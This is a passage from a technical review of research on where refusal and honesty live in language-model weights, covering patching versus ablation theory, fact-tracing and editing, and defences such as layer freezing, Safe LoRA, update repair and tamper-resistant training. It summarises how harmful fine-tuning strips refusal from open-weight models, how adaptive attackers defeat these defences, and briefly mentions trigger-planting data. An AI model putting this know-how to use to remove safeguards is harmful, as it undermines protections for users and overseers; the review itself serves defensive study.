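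Luck probably also inflated the 82%, since it is the best result among roughly 150 scored methods. In a separate audit, where another model invents new scenarios and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, the method lowered the deception score only from 7.5 to 5.7. A method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well, at 5.4. IFEval scores fell by roughly 10 points, which the project's safeguards could not distinguish from noise.

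### One location or several behaviours?

The falsehood mask is the closest thing to a test of whether honest reporting has a single location. If there were one, an edit that fixed one kind of dishonesty should fix the others, but the mask makes models disobey orders to lie without changing incentive-driven lying. When choosing their benchmarks, Chen and colleagues assume rather than show that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are separate mechanisms.

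The shared heads are the best evidence on the other side. In seven models, Pandey also ranked heads by their response to an instruction to lie, and the overlap with the sycophancy ranking was well above chance. But in Gemma-2-2B the overlap was 6 heads out of 15, compared with 13 for judging statements. Agreement about matters of opinion also used many of the same heads, but they wrote along a nearly perpendicular direction, so shared heads are weak evidence that two behaviours are the same.

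These behaviours most plausibly rely on the same judgement of what is true and differ in what overrides it. An order to lie, a confident user and fine-tuning that rewards always answering are different influences, and there is no strong reason to expect training to handle them all in the same weights. On this view, "honesty" is the outcome when none of these influences overrides the model's judgement.

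Running each edit on every test in one model would check this. Someone could apply the falsehood mask and the sycophancy vector to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one at a time, and score each edited model on unanswerable questions, orders to lie, pressure and mistaken users. The tests should also include harmful requests, since a model that has only become more likely to say no would improve on several of the others. Finding what post-training itself changed would take a further step, such as running Arora and colleagues' search with a reward for contradicting the model's own beliefs. The search would then look for rows that make an honest assistant lie when they are reset to their base values.

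## Why tests of the same location can disagree

Two tests of the same weights can lead to opposite conclusions. In Zong and colleagues' transplants, the attention weights transferred little refusal, yet much of the donor's refusal seemed to depend on them. Both results can be right, because adding a component and removing it measure different things. Removing a component also measures something different from replacing its activation with one from another run.

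### Two components and a threshold

Suppose a model refuses when an internal score reaches 1, and the score is 0 in the base model. Post-training changes two components, A and B, so that each adds to the score on harmful prompts. In one assistant each adds 1.2, and in another each adds 0.6. These are the scores that different tests of A would produce:

| Test | Each component adds 1.2 | Each component adds 0.6 |
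|---|---|---|
| Assistant, unchanged | 2.4, refuses | 1.2, refuses |
| Transplant A's weights into the base model | 1.2, refuses | 0.6, answers |
| Reset A's weights in the assistant | 1.2, refuses | 0.6, answers |
| Patch A's activation from the assistant into the base model | 1.2, refuses | 0.6, answers |
| Patch A's activation from the base model into the assistant | 1.2, refuses | 0.6, answers |

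In the first assistant, A and B are each sufficient for refusal, but neither is necessary, because the other can cause refusal alone. In the second, both are necessary, but neither is sufficient. Someone who ran only transplants would conclude that both components store refusal in the first assistant and that neither does in the second. Someone who ran only resets would conclude the reverse.

Activation patching and the weight tests give matching results here because A and B both get their input directly from the prompt. If B only passed on a signal from A, like Sun and colleagues' routing heads, patching B's activation could restore refusal, but transplanting B's weights could not.

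The second assistant behaves like the model in which Arora and colleagues ended refusal by resetting 1% of the weights. This example also suggests why freezing one component during later fine-tuning might not preserve refusal. Neither example can reproduce the drops in refusal that Zong and colleagues saw after adding some blocks.

In these examples, A changes the score by the same amount in every test, so the tests would agree if they measured the score instead of counting refusals. In real networks, the change in score can also differ between tests.

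### What patching and ablation put in a component's place

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, compares patching with ablation, which here means deleting a component's contribution by editing its weights. The model is simple:

F(x) = F₀(x) + Σ αᵢ(x)vᵢ

s(x) = ψ(F(x)) + b

Let F(x) be the model's final state on prompt x. Component i adds a fixed direction vᵢ to this state with strength αᵢ(x), and F₀ is the rest of the state. A linear function ψ and a constant b turn the state into a score s, whose sign determines the decision. Adding one unit of vᵢ changes the score by βᵢ = ψ(vᵢ).

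Now take a source prompt with a positive score and a target prompt with a negative one. An experimenter can patch component i from the source into the target, or ablate it on the target. The target's score changes by

patching: βᵢ[αᵢ(source) − αᵢ(target)]

ablation: −βᵢαᵢ(target)

Patching replaces the component's contribution with its value on another prompt, while ablation replaces it with zero. The two changes are equal only if the component contributes nothing on the source prompt. Otherwise either one can be larger, as in these two cases:

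| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of components | 2 | 3 |
| Contribution of each on the source | 1 | −1 |
| Contribution of each on the target | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Constant | 0 | 3.5 |
| Source score | 2 | 0.5 |
| Target score | −1 | −1 |
| Target score after patching one component | 0.5 (flips) | −0.5 |
| Target score after ablating one component | −0.5 | 0.5 (flips) |

Khemais constructs the first case, in which patching any one component is sufficient to flip the decision, but no single component is necessary for the original decision. The second case follows from the same formulas, though Khemais doesn't construct it.

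The disagreement comes from the replacement value, not from whether a method edits weights or activations. Khemais proves that the two kinds of edit are equivalent when they delete the same direction from a single component, much as in abliteration. Resetting weights to their base-model values would use a third replacement value, the contribution the base weights would make in that position. Arora and colleagues' resets and Wei and colleagues' zeroing could therefore disagree about the same weights.

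The theorem assumes that contributions add up, that removing one leaves everything else unchanged, and that the final decision is linear. The paper also assumes that the behaviour occupies only a few directions, but the proofs don't use this assumption.

The second assumption often fails in a transformer, because later components read what earlier ones write. For an attention head and the MLP in the same layer, Khemais calculates the resulting error:

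Δ = (I − Q)[g(r − η) − g(r)]

Here r is the state after attention, η is what the ablation removes from the head's output, and g is the normalisation followed by the MLP. Q projects onto any directions that the experimenter also removes from the MLP's output. Ablating only the MLP makes η zero, so there is no error. Ablating the head usually changes what the MLP computes, even if the experimenter doesn't ablate the MLP.

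### The theorem in trained networks

Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained from scratch to look up values. Each input lists three key-value pairs, followed by one of two markers and a symbol. The marker indicates whether the symbol is a plain key or a key in a fixed code, which the network must decode before looking up the value.

In one network, patching the output of the first layer's MLP flipped 85% of decisions. Ablating the weights that produce that output still left 57% of answers correct, and nearly all the errors came from treating one kind of symbol as the other. The patching result suggests that the behaviour is located in this MLP, even though the network can often do without it in the ablation test.

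The contrast is slightly less clear than the theorem suggests. The ablation causes errors on 43% of inputs, so the MLP matters a good deal. In the other networks, Khemais removed at most eight directions from an MLP's output, while a patch replaces the whole output. If the same limit applied here, incomplete removal may explain part of the disagreement.

In another network, removing one direction from an attention head made the network decode 93% of the keys that were already plain. When Khemais also ablated the MLP in the same layer, the network made the opposite error, reading 97.7% of the coded keys as plain. An experimenter who had tested only the head would have wrongly predicted the effect of ablating both.

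Across 39 ablations, the additive model predicted the edited network's answers less accurately when the components interacted more strongly (a rank correlation of −0.83). In the first 14 ablations, a cut-off appeared to separate interactions small enough to ignore from those too large, but it failed on the other 25, so there is no known interaction size below which the additive model is reliable.

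A follow-up paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026), extends the analysis to several layers. In the 18 of 39 ablations that touched more than one layer, the median interaction between layers was 0.59 on the score's scale. The median total interaction was only 0.30, because effects within and between layers often cancelled. A formula for one layer therefore can't predict the effect of removing several blocks.

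The follow-up also tests Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on sentences in which one named person gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. For each of five pairs of names, a search found six components that carried the answer. The effects of patching and zeroing these components differed by 0.22 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 is full recovery of the score. Some difference was almost certain because the operations differ, and the theory doesn't predict its size. Only three of the five sets of components allowed a test for interaction, and the results were mixed. Neither study examines refusal or honesty.

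### Releasing an answer and restoring a refusal

*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) patched in both directions to study a form of refusal. The experiments used ordinary chat models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without training them to withhold answers. Each question had two options, A and B. One version of the prompt asked for the letter, and the other told the model to withhold the answer for safety reasons and output exactly "REFUSE".

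A linear probe recovered the withheld letter perfectly from the refusing run. To test whether the model could use it, Liu and colleagues copied the residual stream at one layer and token position from the answering run into the refusing run. At layer 22 or 26, copying only the last position made the model give the right letter every time, though half the outputs still contained a refusal phrase.

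The reverse patch, from the refusing run into the answering run, was less effective. These are the shares of outputs that gave the right answer and that contained an explicit refusal:

| Positions patched | Layer 16, answer | Layer 16, refusal | Layer 22, answer | Layer 22, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 50% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| Last two | 17% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Last three | 0% | 84% | 0% | 17% |
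| Last four | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last three positions hold formatting tokens that open the assistant's turn. Extending the patch by one position completely undid the refusal at layer 16, and Liu and colleagues do not know why. So the patch's effect on refusal depends on which positions it includes, not just how many.

At layer 22, patching two positions eliminated correct answers but produced no refusals. Adding an average "answer-to-refusal" vector had a similar effect. At layer 16, adding it at a strength of 0.5 eliminated correct answers, but refusals reached 84% only at a strength of 2. Counting only missing correct answers would therefore overstate how much refusal an edit had restored.

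The generated text is better evidence of asymmetry than Liu and colleagues' main summary number, which measures the model's preference for the right letter over the wrong one. The one-position patch that releases the answer brings this preference to 100%, whereas the reverse patch leaves it at 50%, and they treat the difference as evidence of asymmetry. But the refusing run itself scores 50%, which is chance for two options, so a reverse patch that perfectly reproduced that run would also score 50%.

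Even there, the two tasks differ in difficulty. Patching one position directly affects the first generated token, which is enough to produce the letter A or B. A refusal may need several tokens, and the unpatched part of the prompt still contains the request for a letter. A control replaced the second prompt's instruction to refuse with an instruction to give the wrong letter. Patching one position then worked in both directions, so conflicting instructions don't always produce the asymmetry.

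In other controls, the model had to answer with a word such as "PASS" or "SKIP". Liu and colleagues report that patches could make the model give the right letter in these cases too, but not whether the reverse patches could make it say the words. If "SKIP" were as hard to produce this way as "REFUSE", the asymmetry would have more to do with leaving the A-or-B format than with refusal.

Patching a single position also made Llama, Mistral and Gemma models answer instead of refusing, while the reverse patches restored few or no refusals. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, however, single-position patches did not change the generated text in either direction. The asymmetry remained only in the models' internal preference between the letters, so the behavioural result may not extend to larger models.

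### How far the constructed task speaks for ordinary refusal

The constructed task instructs a model to decline a harmless question, whereas in ordinary refusal the model detects that a request is harmful and declines without being told to. The experiment can therefore show how a model carries out an instruction to refuse, but it provides little evidence about how post-training made harmful requests trigger refusal. The hidden answer is also only one letter, while a harmful answer may run to several paragraphs that the model hasn't yet generated.

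Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests for speeches, social media threads and blog posts. They kept the 66 of 108 candidate pairs that showed a stable contrast between answering and refusing. Patches at layers 16, 22 and 26 produced a harmful answer in 64%, 62% and 59% of cases, while the reverse patches restored refusal in 45%, 2% and 0%. The gap between the two directions is modest at layer 16 but large in the later layers. Because the researchers selected the cases for stability, these rates don't describe harmful requests in general.

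Refusal is not always hard to induce, despite the asymmetry. Arditi and colleagues made chat models refuse harmless requests by adding one direction at every token position. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' result, because an edit at every position affects much more of the prompt than an edit at one.

No experiment in the study compares weights before and after post-training. Liu and colleagues suggest that alignment may leave answers intact and add a more distributed policy for refusing, but say that testing this would require controlled comparisons of models from the same base. At the layer where patching the whole state worked, patching only the attention output, only the MLP output or a single head had no effect. Those components may still matter, because the whole state also includes everything that earlier layers added.

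### Tracing a fact and editing it

The best-known disagreement between locating and editing concerns facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether causal tracing identifies the best layer at which to change a stored fact. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. The experimenter runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", then runs it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens. Restoring the clean activations at one place shows how much of the right answer's probability returns:

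tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

In this example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. A restoration that raised it to 0.462 would have a tracing effect of 0.5. Hase and colleagues restored MLP activations in five neighbouring layers at a time.

They then used ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix, to replace each fact with a false one. The rewrite score measures how much the edit raises the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing identifies where to edit, the score should be higher for edits at layers with a large tracing effect for that fact.

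For 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a larger causal tracing effect at a layer did not generally mean that ROME could edit the fact more successfully there. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score, a measure of edit success, was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

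Those two percentages are less dramatic than they look, because ROME's rewrite score averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most edits succeeded at nearly every layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in rewrite scores. It explained the most when the edit had to work on the same kind of noisy prompt used in tracing.

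The traced layer can still be a good one to edit. ROME edits layer 6, which was chosen from tracing results averaged over many facts, and this works well. But using one fact's trace to choose the layer for editing that fact does not work. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do, so an edit to another layer can override the stored version. This resembles the assistant with two contributions of 1.2, where either component could cause refusal alone.

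Later work mostly supports them. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that editing every fact at one well-chosen layer often worked nearly as well as editing each fact at its own best layer. On a biographical dataset with GPT-2 XL, rewrite accuracy was 0.89 with the best layer for each fact, 0.83 with the best fixed layer and 0.69 with the layer chosen by causal tracing. They picked the fixed layer on the same test data, which favours it, but layers chosen on other datasets also worked well.

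Tracing can also give different results for the same fact when the prompt is reworded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording. This is only a handful of examples, but the weights were identical each time, so where the fact is stored can't have changed.

The strongest counterexample comes from *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studied models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In one model, LLaDA, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98. In another, Dream, it was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had faded. Tracing can therefore identify good layers to edit in some models, but an experimenter would have to try the edits to know which models.

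Developers of editing methods still use tracing. *Moir* (2026) traces base and instruction-tuned models separately to select six neighbouring layers in each. In Qwen3, instruction tuning moved the peak of the trace from layer 8 to layer 14. Because the trace measures computation during a run rather than storage, this shift does not show that post-training moved the facts.

### Truthfulness edits at random attention heads

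Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness. They started from an earlier method that picks the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads with the most accurate truth probes and adds a truth direction to their outputs. On TruthfulQA, steering these heads worked much better than steering random ones, which seemed to show that they had a special role in truthfulness.

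Wang and Veitch then trained the edits instead of computing them from average activations. They used a preference objective similar to DPO that favored truthful answers over false ones, and they restricted a rank-one update to the chosen heads. At the probe-selected heads, this worked about as well as tuning the output matrices of every attention layer, but it often worked just as well at 16 random heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective as the full tuning, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

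The single-head edits are not entirely local, because each update writes through one head but its strength can depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Even so, the experiment removes the original reason to think the probe-selected heads were special, since their earlier advantage came mostly from a crude edit that suited them better than other heads. With trained edits, they kept only a small lead on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers rather than what it writes.

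## Whether a located behaviour can be protected or repaired

If refusal were stored in a few known layers, a developer could protect it by freezing those layers during later fine-tuning, or restore it afterwards by removing the harmful part of the weight update. Both approaches work against small amounts of harmful data, but neither has worked against someone trying to remove refusal.

Fine-tuning can damage refusal even when nobody intends it. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. The share of harmful requests that it answered without a refusal phrase rose from 3% to 87%. The average harmfulness of its answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose only from 1.06 to 2.25, so many of the new answers can't have been very harmful. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost much less refusal in the same test.

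Freezing and repair both require control over the fine-tuning. A company has that control when customers fine-tune its model through a paid service, but people who download open weights can skip both steps. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that a safeguard for open weights has to be in the model before its release.

### Safety layers and Safe LoRA

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) identified a short run of middle layers that chat models need to distinguish malicious questions from normal ones. They compared the model's internal vectors for different questions, then located the layers more precisely by scaling their weights and measuring the model's tendency to reject harmless questions. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the safety layers are 6 to 12. Their defence keeps these layers fixed while the rest of the model trains,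 and they report that it largely preserves safety without hurting performance on the new task. They tested it by training on ordinary instructions and on data that plants a hidden trigger, but not on plain harmful questions with harmful answers.

Safe LoRA changes the update after training instead. For each weight matrix, Hsu and colleagues compute what post-training changed:

V = W_aligned − W_base

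They then multiply the fine-tuning update ΔW by

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. They replace ΔW with CΔW in the layers where the two have a cosine similarity below a chosen threshold. The assumption is that an update is safer if it changes the weights in the same directions as post-training did.

Suppose V has 0.8 and 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then ‖V‖ is 1, and C has 0.64 and 0.36 on its diagonal. An update column (1, 1) becomes (0.64, 0.36), so C shrinks the whole update, most strongly where post-training changed the weights least.

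Hsu and colleagues present C as a fast approximation to an exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. But when V is square and invertible, this formula is the identity matrix, which leaves every update unchanged. The matrices they fine-tuned in Llama-2-7B-Chat are square, so the good results they report for the exact version must come from numerical error or from how their code computes the inverse. This doesn't affect the results for C, but it undermines the explanation that Safe LoRA works by projecting updates onto a "safety subspace".

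The table gives their results for C. Each cell lists the results for the original, fine-tuned and repaired models, in that order. The summary score measures word overlap with reference summaries, and MT-Bench rates general answers from 1 to 10.

| Model and training data | Harmful requests not refused (%) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 100 harmful examples | 3.0 / 95.8 / 3.0 | MT-Bench 6.3 / 4.5 / 6.3 |
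| Llama-2-7B, 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 3.0 / 45.5 / 8.8 | Summaries 34.0 / 50.7 / 49.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, 100 harmful examples | 7.3 / 94.9 / 6.4 | MT-Bench 5.2 / 5.9 / 5.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 6.4 / 20.6 / 10.3 | Summaries 28.7 / 49.4 / 49.0 |

In the rows with only harmful data, the repaired models score almost the same as the originals, but deleting the whole update would achieve that too. The summary rows are a better test because deleting the update would also remove the new skill. There, the repair removed most of the damage and kept nearly all of that skill. For Llama-3, mixing some safe examples into the training data did slightly better than the repair, at 8.5%. Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method might get around it.

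### Finding the depth where refusal recovers

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested freezing and repair against such attackers. The team, which is not the one that studied toxic vectors in GPT-2, fine-tuned six assistants from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 5 to 100 harmful examples per model.

The first test was whether a damaged model still distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. A probe trained on the original model and applied unchanged to the damaged one had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.995 after 100 harmful examples. In most cases this beat a classifier that only counted words, which scored about 0.84.

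However, the probe's accuracy at its original threshold was 60% or less in 49 of 72 tests. Suppose the original model gives harmless prompts a score of −2 and harmful ones +2, and fine-tuning lowers every score by 5. The order stays the same, so AUROC is still perfect, but the probe labels every prompt harmless. If later layers also respond to the level of the signal, the damaged model might fail to refuse even though the signal still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

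Safety training doesn't seem to be the main source of this information. Lee and colleagues trained new probes on three base models and on the assistants built from them, using the same prompts and chat format. The probes scored between 0.907 and 0.944 on the base models and between 0.946 and 0.976 on the assistants. Post-training therefore raised the scores by at most 0.043, and pretraining had already established most of the distinction. If a probe still works after an attack, that is weak evidence that the safety training survived.

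To find where refusal could recover, researchers ran the original and damaged models on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's state with the original's at every prompt token and every generated token, then let the damaged model's later layers run as usual. The recovery depth is the shallowest tested layer at which this restores at least half as much refusal as replacing the state at the last layer.

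In one set of three Llama-3.1-8B runs, refusal returned abruptly and at the same depth each time. Patching layer 12 gave a refusal rate of at most 0.05, while patching layer 15 gave 0.77 to 0.91. When the patched states came from a harmless prompt instead, refusal never exceeded 0.10, so patching alone doesn't make the model refuse.

The result shows that the damaged later layers can still produce a refusal if they receive the original model's state, which suggests that the earlier layers are the ones to protect.

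### Freezing the earlier layers

Lee and colleagues then froze every layer up to an estimated recovery depth and repeated the attack. An answer counts as a refusal if it is coherent and contains a recognisable refusal phrase. The last two columns give the share of answers that Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, rated unsafe. All ranges cover three runs with 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Frozen layers | Refusal, original | Refusal, frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, frozen |
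|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.89–0.92 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.53–0.74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.49–0.72 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.23–0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.00 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.70–0.86 |

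Freezing half or more of the layers at one end of the network did not preserve refusal in any of the models. It did make the answers less harmful, while freezing the same number of layers at the other end had almost no such effect.

Part of the gap between the two measures arises because the refusal score counts only answers that contain a listed refusal phrase. When asked for a program to steal data from a company, one of the models with frozen layers replied that creating one is "highly illegal and unethical", which matches none of the phrases and so counts as a failure to refuse. With freezing, the share of answers that contained no refusal phrase but that Llama-Guard rated safe rose from 7% to 30%, and two-thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning. Freezing therefore protected more than the refusal scores show, particularly in OLMo-2-13B, but most of the models still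 gave mostly unsafe answers.

Freezing the safety layers that Li and colleagues had published did no better. It left refusal between 0.00 and 0.19 on the four models tested, and freezing an equally wide band of layers elsewhere gave similar results. Li and colleagues had tested milder training data, so these results don't contradict theirs.

The earlier two-weight example, where the model refuses when the product of the weights exceeds 5, shows why protecting the right layers can fail. If a developer freezes the first weight at its post-trained value of 3, fine-tuning can still end refusal by lowering the second from 3 to 1. Knowing that the first weight is necessary doesn't help unless the developer also protects everything else refusal depends on.

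The damage did move in Llama. The recovery depth was layer 15 when Lee and colleagues froze nothing, and layer 27 or 28 when they froze layers 0 to 17. Some movement was inevitable, because the frozen layers are identical in both models and patching them changes nothing. But patching layers 18, 21 and 24 also restored almost no refusal, so the damage moved further than the freezing required. When they froze only layers 0 to 5, the recovery depth stayed at 15.

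In the other five models, the new recovery depth was two to nine layers above the frozen part. For OLMo-2-7B, one run without freezing had a recovery depth of 18, the same as every run with freezing. The evidence that damage moves a long way therefore comes mainly from Llama.

Leaving even fewer layers trainable helped in some models. With only the last layer trainable, refusal stayed at 0.90 to 0.96 in OLMo-2-13B, which gave no unsafe answers, but was no more than 0.13 in Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi. Freezing this much of the network would also leave customers little to fine-tune.

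### When freezing helps

Freezing works much better when there is less harmful data. These are refusal rates after fine-tuning:

| Model and training data | Nothing frozen | Earlier layers frozen | Same number frozen at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5 harmful examples | 0.00–0.05 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.16–0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B, 25 harmful examples | 0.10–0.18 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.30–0.50 |
| Tulu-3-8B, 25 harmful examples | 0.01–0.05 | 0.21–0.52 | 0.01–0.05 |
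| Qwen2.5-14B, 25 harmful examples | 0.00–0.02 | 0.33–0.60 | 0.26–0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5 harmful and 95 harmless examples | 0.00–0.10 | 0.74–0.92 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 harmful and 85 harmless examples | 0.00–0.02 | 0.08–0.14 | 0.00–0.02 |

Patching found layers that are worth protecting against weak damage. The choice of layers matters, since freezing the other end of Llama gives far less protection. The Llama model trained on 5% harmful data learned most of its new task despite the freeze.

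It isn't clear whether the number of harmful examples or their share of the dataset limits the freeze's protection. Five percent of 100 examples is five, and the freeze also protects Llama against five harmful examples alone. At the same percentage, a customer's dataset of 10,000 examples would contain 500 harmful ones, and Lee and colleagues did not test a dataset that large.

### Removing the largest parts of an update

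Lee and colleagues also tested a repair that doesn't require knowing which layers matter. Any weight update can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from largest to smallest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The numbers σ are called singular values, and each pair of vectors u and v is a singular direction. The repair subtracts the first two terms from every matrix that the fine-tune changed. This assumes that most of the effect of a short harmful fine-tune is in those terms.

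Removing the top two directions of the weight update restored refusal to between 0.76 and 1.00 in all four models tested after short fine-tunes of the attention weights alone. Removing two random directions never raised refusal above 0.26, but that control is weak. The top two directions held about 69% of the Llama update's squared size after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, while two random ones would hold an eighth or less on average.

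Another result from the study suggests that the choice of directions does matter. Shrinking the whole Llama update to less than a fifth of its size restored refusal only to between 0.28 and 0.70. Removing the top two directions restored more refusal, even though it left more than half of the update's size.

The repair worked less well when the training changed in ordinary ways. On Llama, it recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after the short attention-only fine-tune, 74% when the fine-tune also changed the MLP weights, and 35% when that wider fine-tune ran for eight passes over the data instead of three. An adversary who knew about the repair could defeat it completely on this model.

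It is also uncertain how much a repair reduces performance on a customer's task. Lee and colleagues took models trained on a mixture of harmful and harmless data and removed as few directions as they needed to restore refusal. The models kept 98% of their improvement at predicting reference answers, but only 28% of the improvement in how closely their own answers matched the references.

### Five checks for a defence

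Lee and colleagues propose five checks before anyone relies on a located behaviour for protection:

1. Test against an attacker who knows the defence. Both freezing and the removal of the top two directions looked promising until they faced one.
2. Report the range of attacks over which the defence works. The Llama freeze holds at five harmful examples and fails by 100, so either result alone would be misleading.
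3. Measure refusals of harmless prompts too. One repair that added a refusal direction to Qwen's activations restored refusal to 0.98, but the model then refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts.
4. Compare the defence with a control of equal strength. A version of Safe LoRA beat simple shrinkage against ordinary attacks on Llama, but against attackers who had adapted to the top-two repair, shrinking the update by the same amount worked just as well.
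5. Give the defender a way to notice failure. A warning score based on the update's singular values caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs, at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Ten of the 11 it missed came from ordinary fine-tunes.

The last check matters even without an attacker, because a company that repairs its customers' models needs to know which repairs failed. The first check matters less when the damage is accidental. For instance, Shi and colleagues' honesty repair doesn't have to resist an adversary if the only threat is a customer's ordinary question-and-answer data, but it would still need testing on harmless requests and across different amounts of training.

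### Accidental damage and over-refusal

For a company that offers fine-tuning, freezing is a reasonable precaution against a few harmful examples that slip into a dataset. It can't replace testing the finished model, especially since harmless data can also weaken safety. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent trade-off in existing defences, in which stronger safety protection tends to reduce performance on the new task.

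Located layers can also be useful without being frozen. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses activations from safety-sensitive layers to find training examples that look harmless but would weaken refusal. Removing those examples reduced the damage from fine-tuning. Filtering only requires the layers to carry useful information about the data, which is much easier to achieve than blocking every way training could remove refusal.

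Protecting refusal may also protect over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that during safety training, the probability of refusing harmful prompts rises and falls together with the probability of refusing harmless prompts that look harmful. It traces this to similar gradients. If a training step moves the weights by −ηg₁, where g₁ is the gradient for a harmful prompt and η is the step size, then the loss on another prompt with gradient g₂ changes by roughly

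ΔL₂ ≈ −η g₁ · g₂

Here each loss is low when the model refuses. With g₁ = (3, 4), g₂ = (3, 3) and η = 0.01, the second loss falls by 0.21, so training on the harmful prompt also teaches the model to refuse the harmless one. The method adds a training stage that pushes the two prompts' internal representations apart, which reduced over-refusal while preserving safety.

A developer who freezes the refusal layers before fixing over-refusal could therefore make over-refusal harder to fix. But repair doesn't have to bring over-refusal back. When Lee and colleagues removed the top two directions, the models refused, on average, under 1% of harmless prompts that look risky, compared with 3.5% for the original models.

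### Training models to resist tampering

Since an attack can move to unprotected layers, another option is to make safety harder to remove from the whole network. Tamper-resistant training does this before release. The best-known method, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the starting weights so that the model stays safe afterwards. In outline, it looks for weights θ that make this sum small:

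L_safety(A(θ)) + λL_ordinary(θ)

A(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and λ is the weight given to ordinary abilities. Other methods disrupt harmful representations throughout the network.

Developers of such defences have often reported resistance to thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but outside testers have found that the best last only several hundred. The most systematic test so far is by Hossain and colleagues, who attacked 21 open models in nine ways, with many settings for each attack, and scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

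Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five with extra defences. TAR did best among the defended models, lowering the highest score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model's MMLU-Pro score was 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

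Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect in the other two. One of the seven, from *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), uses localisation to separate the neurons that matter for safety from those needed for general abilities. It changed average harmfulness by at most 0.04 in the two assistant models.

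The defences did better against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings, a method called Booster lowered harmfulness in Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and TAR lowered it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or higher. Like freezing, these methods may help with accidental damage but don't stop a determined attacker.

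Most of the models tested had up to 8 billion parameters, but in a smaller trial, undefended models with 32 and 70 billion were just as easy to tamper with. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that simple attacks got past TAR and a second safeguard in 16% to 96% of attempts, though an additional training step made both harder to bypass.

### Releasing base weights beside safety-tuned ones

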